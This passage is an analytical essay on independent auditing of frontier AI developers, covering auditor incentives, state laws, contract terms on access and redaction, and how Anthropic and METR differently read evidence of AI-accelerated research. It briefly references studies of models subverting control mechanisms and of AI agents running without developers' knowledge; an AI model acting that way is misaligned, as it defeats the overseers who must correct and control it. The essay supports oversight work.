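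In principle, licensed verifiers could preserve several readings of the same rule, since each could develop its own methods. But AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay republished by the Institute for Law and AI, objects that developers would typically select and pay their verifiers, so competition would reward the interpretations that clients prefer. Verifiers would risk losing their licences if the government caught them being too lenient, but the same threat existed in Gujarat, and plants there could still buy favourable audits cheaply. A licensing agency would therefore need back-checks and a willingness to use them.

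The FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to retain licensed verifiers that report to federal overseers. Connecticut has enacted a pilot under which its consumer-protection department may approve up to five verifiers. Their certificates would help a company in court without fully protecting it from liability. A company might therefore want a certificate mainly as evidence for its defence, and one that was easy to get would help nearly as much as one that required a rigorous review, unless courts examined how the verifier had reached its conclusion.

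### The Illinois and California laws

Illinois was the first state to require frontier developers to hire an auditor. Its law, SB 315, requires audits only of companies that train the largest models and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the audits are annual and begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later.

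Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer selects the auditor and may pay it. The payment can't depend on the results, and neither company may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must have relevant expertise, and its report must disclose the audit team's conflicts of interest and explain how the auditor manages them.

These rules would stop an auditor from owning shares in its client, but their effect on consulting is less clear. An auditor that earns ten times its audit fee from advising the developer arguably has a financial interest in it, but the act's definitions don't cover "financial interest". The audit section also sets no cooling-off period or limit on how long an auditor may serve, and it doesn't require the state to approve the developer's choice. Because the developer retains an auditor annually, it can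 replace a critical one without dismissing it, by hiring another firm the next year. A ban on paying for results does little about this, because the developer can still reward a favourable report with another contract.

California took the opposite approach and began to regulate auditors without requiring anyone to hire them. Governor Newsom signed two bills on 9 September 2026, including SB 813, which AI Frontiers had reported as failed. The version AI Frontiers described would have let developers earn a shield from liability, but the signed version does not. The enacted text, reprinted in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), makes an audit relevant but not conclusive evidence in a lawsuit over harm.

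SB 813 gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for designating verification organisations. A developer that wants an audit chooses an organisation and pays it reasonable market rates that do not depend on the result. The agency must consider whether an organisation depends on the assessed company for its operations or management, and whether it reaches its conclusions free of the company's control. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation, for reasons including conflicts of interest. Each year a designated organisation must report funding changes relevant to its independence.

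SB 813 also lets auditors propose their own metrics and methods. They must submit these when they apply, and the agency must consider how well they identify them. This allows auditors to disagree with developers and with one another. But the agency must consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts, so developers will have some influence over who may audit them. In *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, the office of the bill's sponsor, State Senator Jerry McNerney, calls the framework the first of its kind in the nation, although Connecticut had already enacted its pilot.

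The second bill, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors, as CIO Dive reports. According to the bill digest published by CalMatters, an auditor may not seek or accept a job with a client while working on its audit. An auditor also may not take on an audit if a financial, business, employment or other relationship could reasonably be expected to impair its independence. That test is broad enough to cover a large consulting contract, but the Illinois wording may not be. The agency can investigate violations and remove an auditor from the registry. But the employment rule applies only during the audit, so a client could offer the lead auditor a job soon after the audit ends.

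Neither state has adopted the main features of the Gujarat reform. A developer can still choose its auditor, pay it directly and look for a new one afterwards.

### Insurers and donors

AI Frontiers proposes mandatory liability insurance in place of verifiers that developers choose. Developers would still choose their insurer and pay its premium, so they could shop for a lenient one. But the insurer would assess the risk with its own capital at stake, because it would have to pay claims if it missed a danger, whereas an auditor may never lose money for the same mistake.

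An insurer's care will depend on how much it might have to pay. Suppose a model has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $20 billion of damage, and an inspection would halve that chance. The inspection would prevent $10 million of expected damage, but if the policy pays at most $1 billion, the inspection would save the insurer only $500,000. A $2 million inspection would be well worth it to the public, but the insurer would gain from paying for it only if the policy limit were above $4 billion. A legislature could require high limits or make inspection a condition of cover, but insurers may not want to sell such policies. Brundage and colleagues report that some insurers have asked governments about excluding AI risks, and recommend that governments answer quickly.

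An insurer also has a different aim from an auditor, since it wants to know which losses it might have to pay for. A model could cross a danger threshold without making a claim likely this year, so an insurer is a useful additional reader of the evidence but a poor substitute for an auditor whose mandate is to interpret the threshold.

Donations can replace the fees that developers pay auditors. METR gets most of its income from donations and a small part from a contract with the European AI Office. It refuses money from AI companies and can't accept donations that frontier company employees make or direct. It does accept free use of the companies' models, which it describes as "significant free tokens", for its evaluations, research and engineering. Without a law that compels access, METR and a developer have to agree to work together, and either can withdraw.

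A developer can therefore punish a critical report by refusing to work with METR again. METR would lose its view of the company's internal evidence and some free computing, but no fees, so it is freer to criticise than a firm that needs the contract to pay its staff. Donors have opinions too, and a ban on gifts from AI companies' employees doesn't by itself cover gifts from investors in those companies, a connection that METR's critics have raised. METR's policy is to avoid conflicts where it can and disclose the rest in its reports. Donors also might not be willing to fund a thorough audit of every developer every year, and they could stop giving at any time.

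METR prototyped the idea of tying a developer's safeguards to measurements of what its models can do, and many developers have since adopted policies based on that idea. METR therefore probably understands these policies unusually well, but it may also share some of their assumptions. A developer that already works with METR would learn more from a second auditor with a different background, such as industrial safety or military intelligence, than from one that grew out of the same community as METR.

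The table below compares who holds each power. In the proposals, some entries are the likely default rather than a fixed rule.

| Arrangement | Who selects the auditor | Who pays | Who can end its work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat experiment | Researchers, at random | Central pool | Researchers and regulator |
| US public companies since 2002 | Independent directors, usually with a shareholder vote | Company | Independent directors; the PCAOB can bar a firm |
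| Brundage and colleagues' proposal | Developer, on standard terms | Developer, until a better model exists | Developer; an auditor of auditors can revoke accreditation |
| GovAI's compliance reviews | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Licensed verifiers | Developer, from a licensed list | Developer | Developer; the state can revoke a licence |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Developer | Developer, by hiring another firm next year |
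| Mandatory insurance | Insurer, which the developer selects | Developer, through its premium | Insurer; the developer can change insurers |
| METR | METR and the developer, by agreement | Donors | METR or the developer; donors can stop funding it |

### Ending an engagement

A developer that can't dismiss its auditor for several years has less power over what the auditor reports. Suppose an audit firm earns $2 million a year in profit from a developer, and can expect to keep the client for five years if it is agreeable. If a critical report in the first year would lose the firm the remaining four, honesty would cost it $8 million. Suppose also that a back-check has a 20% chance of exposing a false report, and that exposure would cost the firm $30 million in lost business. The expected cost of a false report is then only $6 million, so the firm still gains by filing one. A guaranteed three-year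 term would cut the cost of honesty to $4 million, and the same back-check would then be enough to deter a false report. Without the back-check, the firm would still gain $4 million from a false report, even with the guaranteed term.

A fixed term can leave a company stuck with an incompetent auditor, so someone needs the power to end the term early. Independent directors are better placed to do this than the managers whose work the auditor has criticised. In financial regulation, disclosure is another safeguard. An American public company that changes its auditor must generally disclose within four business days whether the auditor resigned or was dismissed, and describe any recent disagreements over accounting. The departing auditor then writes a letter stating whether it agrees with the company's statement.

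The companies that signed the White House Accord were to engage outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and no law prevents them from putting similar terms in their contracts. One version might read:

The auditor serves for three years. Only the independent directors may end the engagement early, and they must give written reasons. When the engagement ends, the company and the auditor each send the directors and the regulator a list of the thresholds they interpreted differently. The next auditor receives the previous auditor's measurements immediately, but sees the previous auditor's interpretations only after writing its own.

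Waiting to share the previous auditor's interpretation would take the new auditor more time, since it would have to work through difficult wording that its predecessor had already studied. But an auditor that starts from its predecessor's interpretation may simply keep it, and the company would have paid to change firms without getting a second interpretation.

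## Agreeing on access, redaction and the right to publish

A fixed term stops a developer from dismissing an auditor over a critical report, but the developer can still shape the report by controlling what the auditor sees and publishes. An auditor that works only from material the developer selected, or publishes only what the developer approves, tends to repeat the developer's interpretation even when it tries to form its own.

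### How selected evidence carries a reading with it

In the earlier dispute over long-range autonomy, the company counts automatic restarts as human help and the auditor doesn't. Suppose the company holds records of 200 long tasks. In 150, the model ran without restarts and never finished. In the other 50, a simple program restarted it every few hours, and it finished 20. The auditor asks for the evidence on autonomy, and the company sends the 150 records it considers relevant. The auditor reports no successes in 150 attempts. Nobody has lied, and the auditor still holds its own reading, but it never saw a case where the two readings give different answers.

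Now suppose the auditor searches the records itself, finds the 20 successes and concludes that the model crossed the threshold. The company removes every mention of the restart program from the published report because the program is confidential. Outsiders see the auditor's conclusion without the evidence for it, while the company can explain its own reading at length, so the company's reading will look better supported than it is.

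Removing evidence does more damage in AI than in accounting. Investors can use an accountant's short opinion without seeing the ledgers because accountants work to detailed common standards. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the field has no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control, and that companies don't make standardised safety claims an auditor could verify. (Cotra works at METR but was writing for herself.) Until such standards exist, an auditor's conclusion depends heavily on the auditor's judgement, which outsiders can't assess without the evidence.

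METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI for their investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report, they spent six days there over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. If the contract had limited them to two days, they would have had to write their report from the incomplete set.

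Brundage and colleagues' four AI Assurance Levels also give a rough measure of access. An audit limited to two days with files the company picked would rank near the bottom, and even one with access to an employee's laptop wouldn't reach the top level. A contract could name the level the audit is meant to reach, so that nobody mistakes a narrow check for a broad one.

### The developers' case for control

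Developers have good reasons to worry about leaks. People familiar with the talks told Reuters that AI companies fear embedded staff could take proprietary information to rivals. Several of those rivals use the same evaluators. METR, for example, has worked with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that some safety information could help malicious actors, and that details of the company's computing power and training are commercially sensitive.

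Hackers also target evaluators. In a security update, METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its account for public AI models in March and ran up a substantial bill. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and increased its security spending.

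According to Reuters, the companies and evaluators have discussed two precautions. A company employee could watch the embedded team at work, or the company could bar evaluators from working inside another developer at the same time. An observer would make it hard for anyone to speak candidly, since staff would be criticising their employer in front of a colleague. Barring evaluators from working inside two developers at once would reduce the risk of a direct leak, but there are so few qualified evaluators that some developers might be left without one.

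Separate teams would be a less burdensome precaution, and METR already does something similar. Its post on confidentiality (METR, 2026) describes sorting information into six levels. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model or which developer made it, and they refer to it by a codename.

The hardest disputes concern confidential information that is also evidence of danger. A developer can often resolve them by sharing the information with the auditor but not the public. When METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report in 2025, Anthropic gave it an unpublished figure for how much the effective computing power behind its models had grown. METR could use the figure to check how far the new model was a continuation of earlier ones, which outsiders had to take on trust.

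### Anthropic's three tiers

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that embedded evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence". But on 5 October Reuters' sources said both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

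Ten days later, Anthropic announced a three-tier system, which NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes as follows.

- In the first tier, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- In the second, they receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, which they can challenge publicly.
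- In the third, they have access close to an employee's, with publication rights similar to those in the second tier.

METR is the only evaluator in the third tier. Six of its employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions only in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted.

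An oversight body with the right to criticise a redaction can show outsiders what to ask for. Suppose a report contains the sentence "Anthropic removed two paragraphs about training, which were our main reason for calling the risk moderate, and we don't think the removal was justified." A regulator that reads it knows which two paragraphs to request. The company also has to consider whether a redaction is worth the embarrassment.

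News reports differ on how Anthropic limits what it shares with METR. According to NDTV, customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are "off limits" to METR. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* instead lists customer data, privileged information and certain architecture details as things Anthropic can redact. METR can still take a redacted detail into account because it has seen it, but if it never sees the architecture, it can't tell whether the missing information would change its interpretation and has little basis for objecting. A contract should list information that is off limits separately from information that can be redacted.

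SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and has already published a pilot review of the previous one. Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators while they learn how its models work and build a relationship with the company. New evaluators might well misunderstand a test, and an account of biological risks could contain dangerous details, but Anthropic could correct the errors and redact the details without having the right to block the whole report.

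Anthropic also plans to consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review. SecureBio may write exactly what it thinks, but it knows that the company it is judging will make that decision. Anthropic could remove most of the pressure this creates by publishing its criteria before the review starts. For example, it might give more access and wider publication rights to any evaluator that completes two reviews without a leak or a serious factual error.

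UA.News reports that Anthropic has compared its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators station permanent examiners inside the largest banks. The daily work may be similar, but bank examiners are there by law, so a bank can't remove them for asking about a subject it doesn't want examined. METR is at Anthropic because the company agreed to have it.

### OpenAI's four agreements

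On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four organisations get access to some of the resources OpenAI's own researchers use, such as source code, training data and discussions with staff, "based on what each evaluation needs". The terms vary a good deal between them.

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. According to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will investigate whether models try to subvert the mechanisms that keep them, or their successors, aligned and under control. Their access covers only agreed claims, specific models and set periods. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI can withhold information if sharing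 it would be technically infeasible, insecure or a risk to intellectual property, but not because the information is unfavourable.

A similar rule governs redactions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not just because a finding looks bad. The rule is worth having, but a company can often remove unfavourable facts about an unreleased model without openly breaking it, because those facts are usually confidential too. Apollo could test a redaction by asking how OpenAI treats the same kind of fact when it is favourable. For example, if OpenAI has published the number of training runs it checked when the results were good, it can't easily claim that the number is confidential when the results are bad.

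Apollo also can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team left all restarted tasks out of its autonomy tests. Apollo can publish this if it finds the test records. Otherwise, it must ask OpenAI to confirm her account. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions, according to terms quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

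This rule protects OpenAI from rumours and from employees who are mistaken. It works reasonably well for facts that leave records, such as which tests the company ran, but badly for interpretations. Employees' memories may be the only evidence of how a team understood a threshold before its managers chose an official reading, and OpenAI is unlikely to attest that its staff once held a reading it now rejects. A better rule would let the auditor publish an employee's recollection as one person's account, without naming her, next to the company's reply.

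Apollo can talk only to employees OpenAI has approved, although it can suggest candidates. The size of the approved list matters even if OpenAI chooses it fairly. Suppose 40 people worked on a training run and three of them know about a serious flaw. If OpenAI approved eight of the 40 at random, the list would have about a 50% chance of including at least one of the three. With 20 approved, the chance would be about 88%. If an employee who isn't on the list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which will probably discourage the people with the most awkward things to report.

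Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks from early December reviewing OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms in unusual detail. Transluce takes no payment, and OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce embeds. Transluce can ask for more access during the review, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it, but Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Under these terms, if OpenAI refused to share the restart records, readers would know that the 150 remaining records were not all of the evidence.

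Transluce has editorial control of its report, with two restrictions. OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The second restriction could hide the most important findings, because developers often use their newest and most capable models internally before releasing them. But Transluce will give a complete, unredacted version to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, and can also take disputes there. The committee, which can halt a release, will therefore see Transluce's interpretation together with its evidence, even if the public never does.

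METR has more freedom in its own work for OpenAI. It will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI chose the run, but METR sets its own priorities within it. METR can also revise its searches and experiments as it learns more, including to follow up findings that neither side expected when they signed the agreement.

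Goodfire's role is closer to consulting. Its staff will study the internal workings of OpenAI's models to help monitor and debug training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that this work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Goodfire will also publish what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work, which may well make the models safer. But a developer that needs an external auditor to satisfy the White House Accord shouldn't count a firm whose main job is to help its researchers as that auditor.

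### Whether OpenAI kept Altman's promise

On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Critics argue that the November agreements fall well short of that promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, one of the researchers OpenAI dismissed, objects that the company has hired the assessors "to do a specific job" and calls the September promise an "awkward overpromise" that it wants to back away from quietly.

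OpenAI replies that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects its relationships with assessors to deepen. It says assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and ask the company for a formal statement about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with assessors, describes the access as deep and aimed at the tools and models that matter most for checking key safety claims.

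The critics are right about the wording of the promise, since Transluce itself writes that its access "is not comparable to" an employee's. OpenAI's defence is stronger on whether the work will be useful, because six people with four months and the right training data can learn a lot about one claim. But OpenAI has to agree to the claim first. An assessor confined to agreed claims will probably investigate only the dangers OpenAI already recognises, while one that can read Slack might discover that engineers are worried about something else.

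Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives assessors better terms in every respect. Apollo and Transluce have less access at OpenAI than METR has at Anthropic, but they can publish their conclusions without the approval that SecureBio needs. OpenAI presented its agreements as part of its commitments under the White House Accord, which sets no minimum for access. Transluce expects broader access in a second assessment in early 2027.

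### Quiet exits and good relations

An auditor can have generous formal rights and still hesitate to use them. The best account of this comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May. It covers a pilot assessment of whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without their developers' knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and answered questions about how it used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, then wrote the public report after the companies had approved which non-public information it could disclose.

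The companies saw a draft of the public report a week before publication but couldn't veto it. Under some earlier agreements, METR had needed their approval to publish. But until a company had approved the use of its information, it could leave the pilot without METR telling anyone, so the public might never have known if a fifth company had joined and then withdrawn.

If companies can withdraw without the public knowing, the published results can mislead even if every finding is accurate. Suppose an evaluator assesses 100 companies and finds serious problems at 20. If 10 of those 20 withdraw, the public sees 90 assessments with 10 serious problems, so the rate appears to be 11% instead of 20%. METR had a reason to offer this option, because the process was new and a company might have refused to join without a way out. It also acknowledges that it didn't design the pilot to provide robust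 accountability. In later rounds, an evaluator could let companies leave at any time but publish that they left and at what stage.

METR admits that its need for good relations with developers affected its decisions. It offered the silent exit partly for this reason, and set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. METR and Redwood also admitted that, in the Hugging Face investigation, they worried a harsh report might deter developers from calling in outsiders after the next serious incident. They stood by their findings in both cases.

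Leaving out a weak claim is often just good editing. It becomes a bias only if flattering claims are held to a lower standard, and an evaluator could check this by having a colleague who doesn't deal with the developer review both flattering and unflattering claims. Redactions are harder to get right. In the pilot, METR noted a redaction explicitly only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it calls a subjective judgement. A detail that METR considers minor might change the conclusion of a body with a different interpretation. The number of automatic restarts, for example, would seem unimportant to an auditor that doesn't count them as human help but crucial to a regulator that does. Auditors should therefore mark every redaction.

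Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR publishes its principles for working with developers and disclosed the concessions it made in the pilot. A newer firm that hopes for a second contract might make more concessions and disclose fewer of them.

### A checklist for the contract

The table compares a weak and a strong form of each term. Several of the weak forms appear in the agreements above. The strong forms are suggestions that would need adjusting to the developer's security risks. If the parties can't agree on all of them, the auditor should give up some detail in its public report before it gives up access or the right to disclose its limits. It can still explain a redacted finding to the board committee, but only if it has seen the evidence.

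| Term | Weak form | Strong form |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The developer chooses the claims and models | The auditor sets priorities and can add questions |
| Records | The developer sends what it considers relevant | The auditor searches the records itself and gets a list of anything the developer withholds |
| Refused requests | The auditor keeps them confidential | The auditor publishes each request, the answer and the effect on its conclusions |
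| Interviews | Only approved employees, with a company observer | Anyone who worked on the subject, in private |
| Employees' statements | The auditor publishes them only if the company attests to them | The auditor publishes them as unnamed employees' accounts, with the company's reply |
| Technical secrets | The auditor never sees them | Named auditors see them in a secure room and leave them out of the public report |
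| Grounds for redaction | Anything the developer calls confidential | A short list of categories, which the developer applies equally to good and bad findings |
| Notice of redactions | The auditor mentions those it thinks important | The auditor marks every one and can say publicly that it disagrees |
| Approval to publish | The developer must approve the report | The developer has 14 days to correct errors and request redactions, and then the auditor publishes |
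| Internal models | The auditor can never publish its results | The auditor publishes when the model is released or after six months, whichever comes first |
| Unredacted report | Only management receives it | The independent board committee receives it at the same time as management |
| Auditor's staff | The developer can reject anyone without a reason | The developer can reject someone only for a security risk or conflict of interest, in writing |
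| Early exit | The developer can leave silently | The auditor publishes the date and the stage the work had reached |
| Future access | The developer decides after reading the report | Both sides agree on the criteria before work starts |

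## Recording two readings of the same evidence: AI research speed at Anthropic

Good access terms let an auditor reach a different conclusion from the developer's, but a board or regulator can use the disagreement only if both sides record exactly what they disagree about. In 2026 Anthropic and METR both examined internal data on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic reported in September that it hadn't reached its threshold of a doubling in the pace of progress. METR reported in November that progress was about twice as fast as before. Both statements can be true, although they look contradictory.

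### Anthropic's threshold and its September finding

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. According to Zinner (2026) in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, the company can meet it in two ways. One is to have a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is to make as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the baseline rate.

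- Anthropic must "observe or expect" the doubling.
- It compares the current pace with two baselines, which are the pace it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help.
- Automation of research or engineering must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, rather than, for example, more staff or computing power.
- If the trend continues, it must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

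Doubling researchers' productivity isn't enough, because research as a whole speeds up less than the tasks AI helps with most, as in the earlier coding example.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026 and concluded in the model's system card that it hadn't reached the doubling. The card put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) That figure alone doesn't rule out a doubling, since 1.5 is a minimum.

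### METR's estimate

METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. METR staff had worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half people full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and Anthropic employees' use of AI. They neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, as Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

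METR concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Well-specified tasks are ones a program or a language model can grade, such as fixing a bug that an automatic test detects. METR is less sure how far the gains extend to messier work, such as deciding which experiment to run next.

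The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR found that AECI scores grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa notes that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how difficulty varies across tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

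The estimate also depends on which models are included. Anthropic's system card for another model, Haiku 5.5, had reported a speed-up of 1.7 times. METR's figure is higher because it included new models that Anthropic hadn't released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of these finished training between July and October. But when METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

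METR guesses that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but thinks factors other than AI probably mattered a lot in late 2025. The interviews gave some support to both explanations. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now try far more ideas with AI's help. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

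In informal Slack polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave these answers little weight because staff had put little effort into them and the polls measured only personal productivity.

Most of the METR team that worked on the assessment supported the estimate of about twice the earlier rate, but significant disagreement remained after they had seen the internal evidence. In such cases, an auditor should publish the minority's estimate and reasons along with its dissent, because a board would have a reason to wait if the minority's estimate were 1.3 times the earlier rate and a reason to hurry if it were 3 times.

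### Whether the two conclusions conflict

Anthropic's September finding was about whether it had met the test in its policy, while METR estimated how fast capabilities were improving in October, when Anthropic had newer internal models.

The baselines also differ. Suppose an index of capabilities rose by 10 points a year between March 2024 and October 2025 and now rises by 20. Progress is twice as fast on METR's comparison. If Anthropic had once sustained 12 points a year without AI's help, the current pace is only 20/12 = 1.67 times that rate, which falls short of doubling against one of the policy's two baselines. If AI was already helping in 2025, and the company would have managed only 8 points a year without it, the current pace is 20/8 = 2.5 times the policy's other baseline. METR warns that Anthropic's early growth may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent acceleration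 look larger than it is.

People can also disagree about how much of the doubling must come from AI. If progress is 100% faster and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has made it 80% faster, or 1.8 times the old rate. Someone who thinks AI must double the pace by itself would say Anthropic falls short. The policy requires only that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and 80% is surely substantial.

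A reader who accepts all of METR's measurements therefore still has to interpret the policy. Ajeya Cotra read her METR colleagues' report alongside the policy and wrote, in a post that thezvi quotes, that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already. Her view conflicts with Anthropic's September finding only if she thinks the company had crossed it by then.

### What Anthropic removed from the report

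Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the assessment, a broader right than it has under METR's later agreement as an embedded evaluator. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions freely, but it writes that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the removed evidence included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

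METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had used its redaction rights and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and described other important redactions where they affected the text. Readers can therefore tell which conclusions they have to take partly on trust. But METR acknowledges that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the confidential information, and that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than METR would like.

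Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions on the day METR published. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would give competitors a roadmap, which would worsen the risks that concern METR. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said AI was speeding up the company's research, though it was "hard to say exactly how much". He also promised a company report in the coming weeks on the speed of progress and where Anthropic stood against its policy.

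His argument is strongest for research techniques, which a rival could copy. It is weaker for a ratio that Anthropic's own forecasts imply, because a rival would learn little from it about how to go faster. Anthropic could also show the evidence to people who don't compete with it. thezvi endorses journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company, which could give legislators METR's full report of about 100 pages without publishing it.

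Anthropic withheld from METR a small amount of evidence that it considered too sensitive. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

### METR's reviews of the February and August risk reports

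Anthropic publishes periodic risk reports on its models, and METR has reviewed the sections on automated research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that METR judges major claims on three separate questions: whether the report gives adequate information, whether its analysis is rigorous, and whether METR agrees with the claim. A single overall verdict would not easily have captured METR's view of the February report, because METR agreed with its conclusion but not with the argument for it.

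In February Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed a very low risk of catastrophe from automating research. It relied partly on a survey of staff who used Opus 4.6. In its May review, METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and the summary counted a missing response as a negative one. METR also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI would greatly speed up research long before automating all of it.

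METR agreed with the report's conclusion because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field of research. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the report. If METR had written only "we agree", Anthropic would have had less reason to improve its survey.

Anthropic published its next report on 14 August, covering February to July. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "low", but with less conviction than before, because its best task-based tests had saturated. Models score so well on a saturated test that it no longer distinguishes between them. ai.rud.is describes the "low" rating as unchanged, but METR's review of the February report gives that report's conclusion as "very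 low".

The August report did discuss the pace of research, and METR reviewed it with access to a private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thinks the company may plausibly have crossed its early-warning threshold by then.

Brinsa reports that the public version described research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, but added that the company's overall speedup might plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly 2" would have told readers more than "less than 2".

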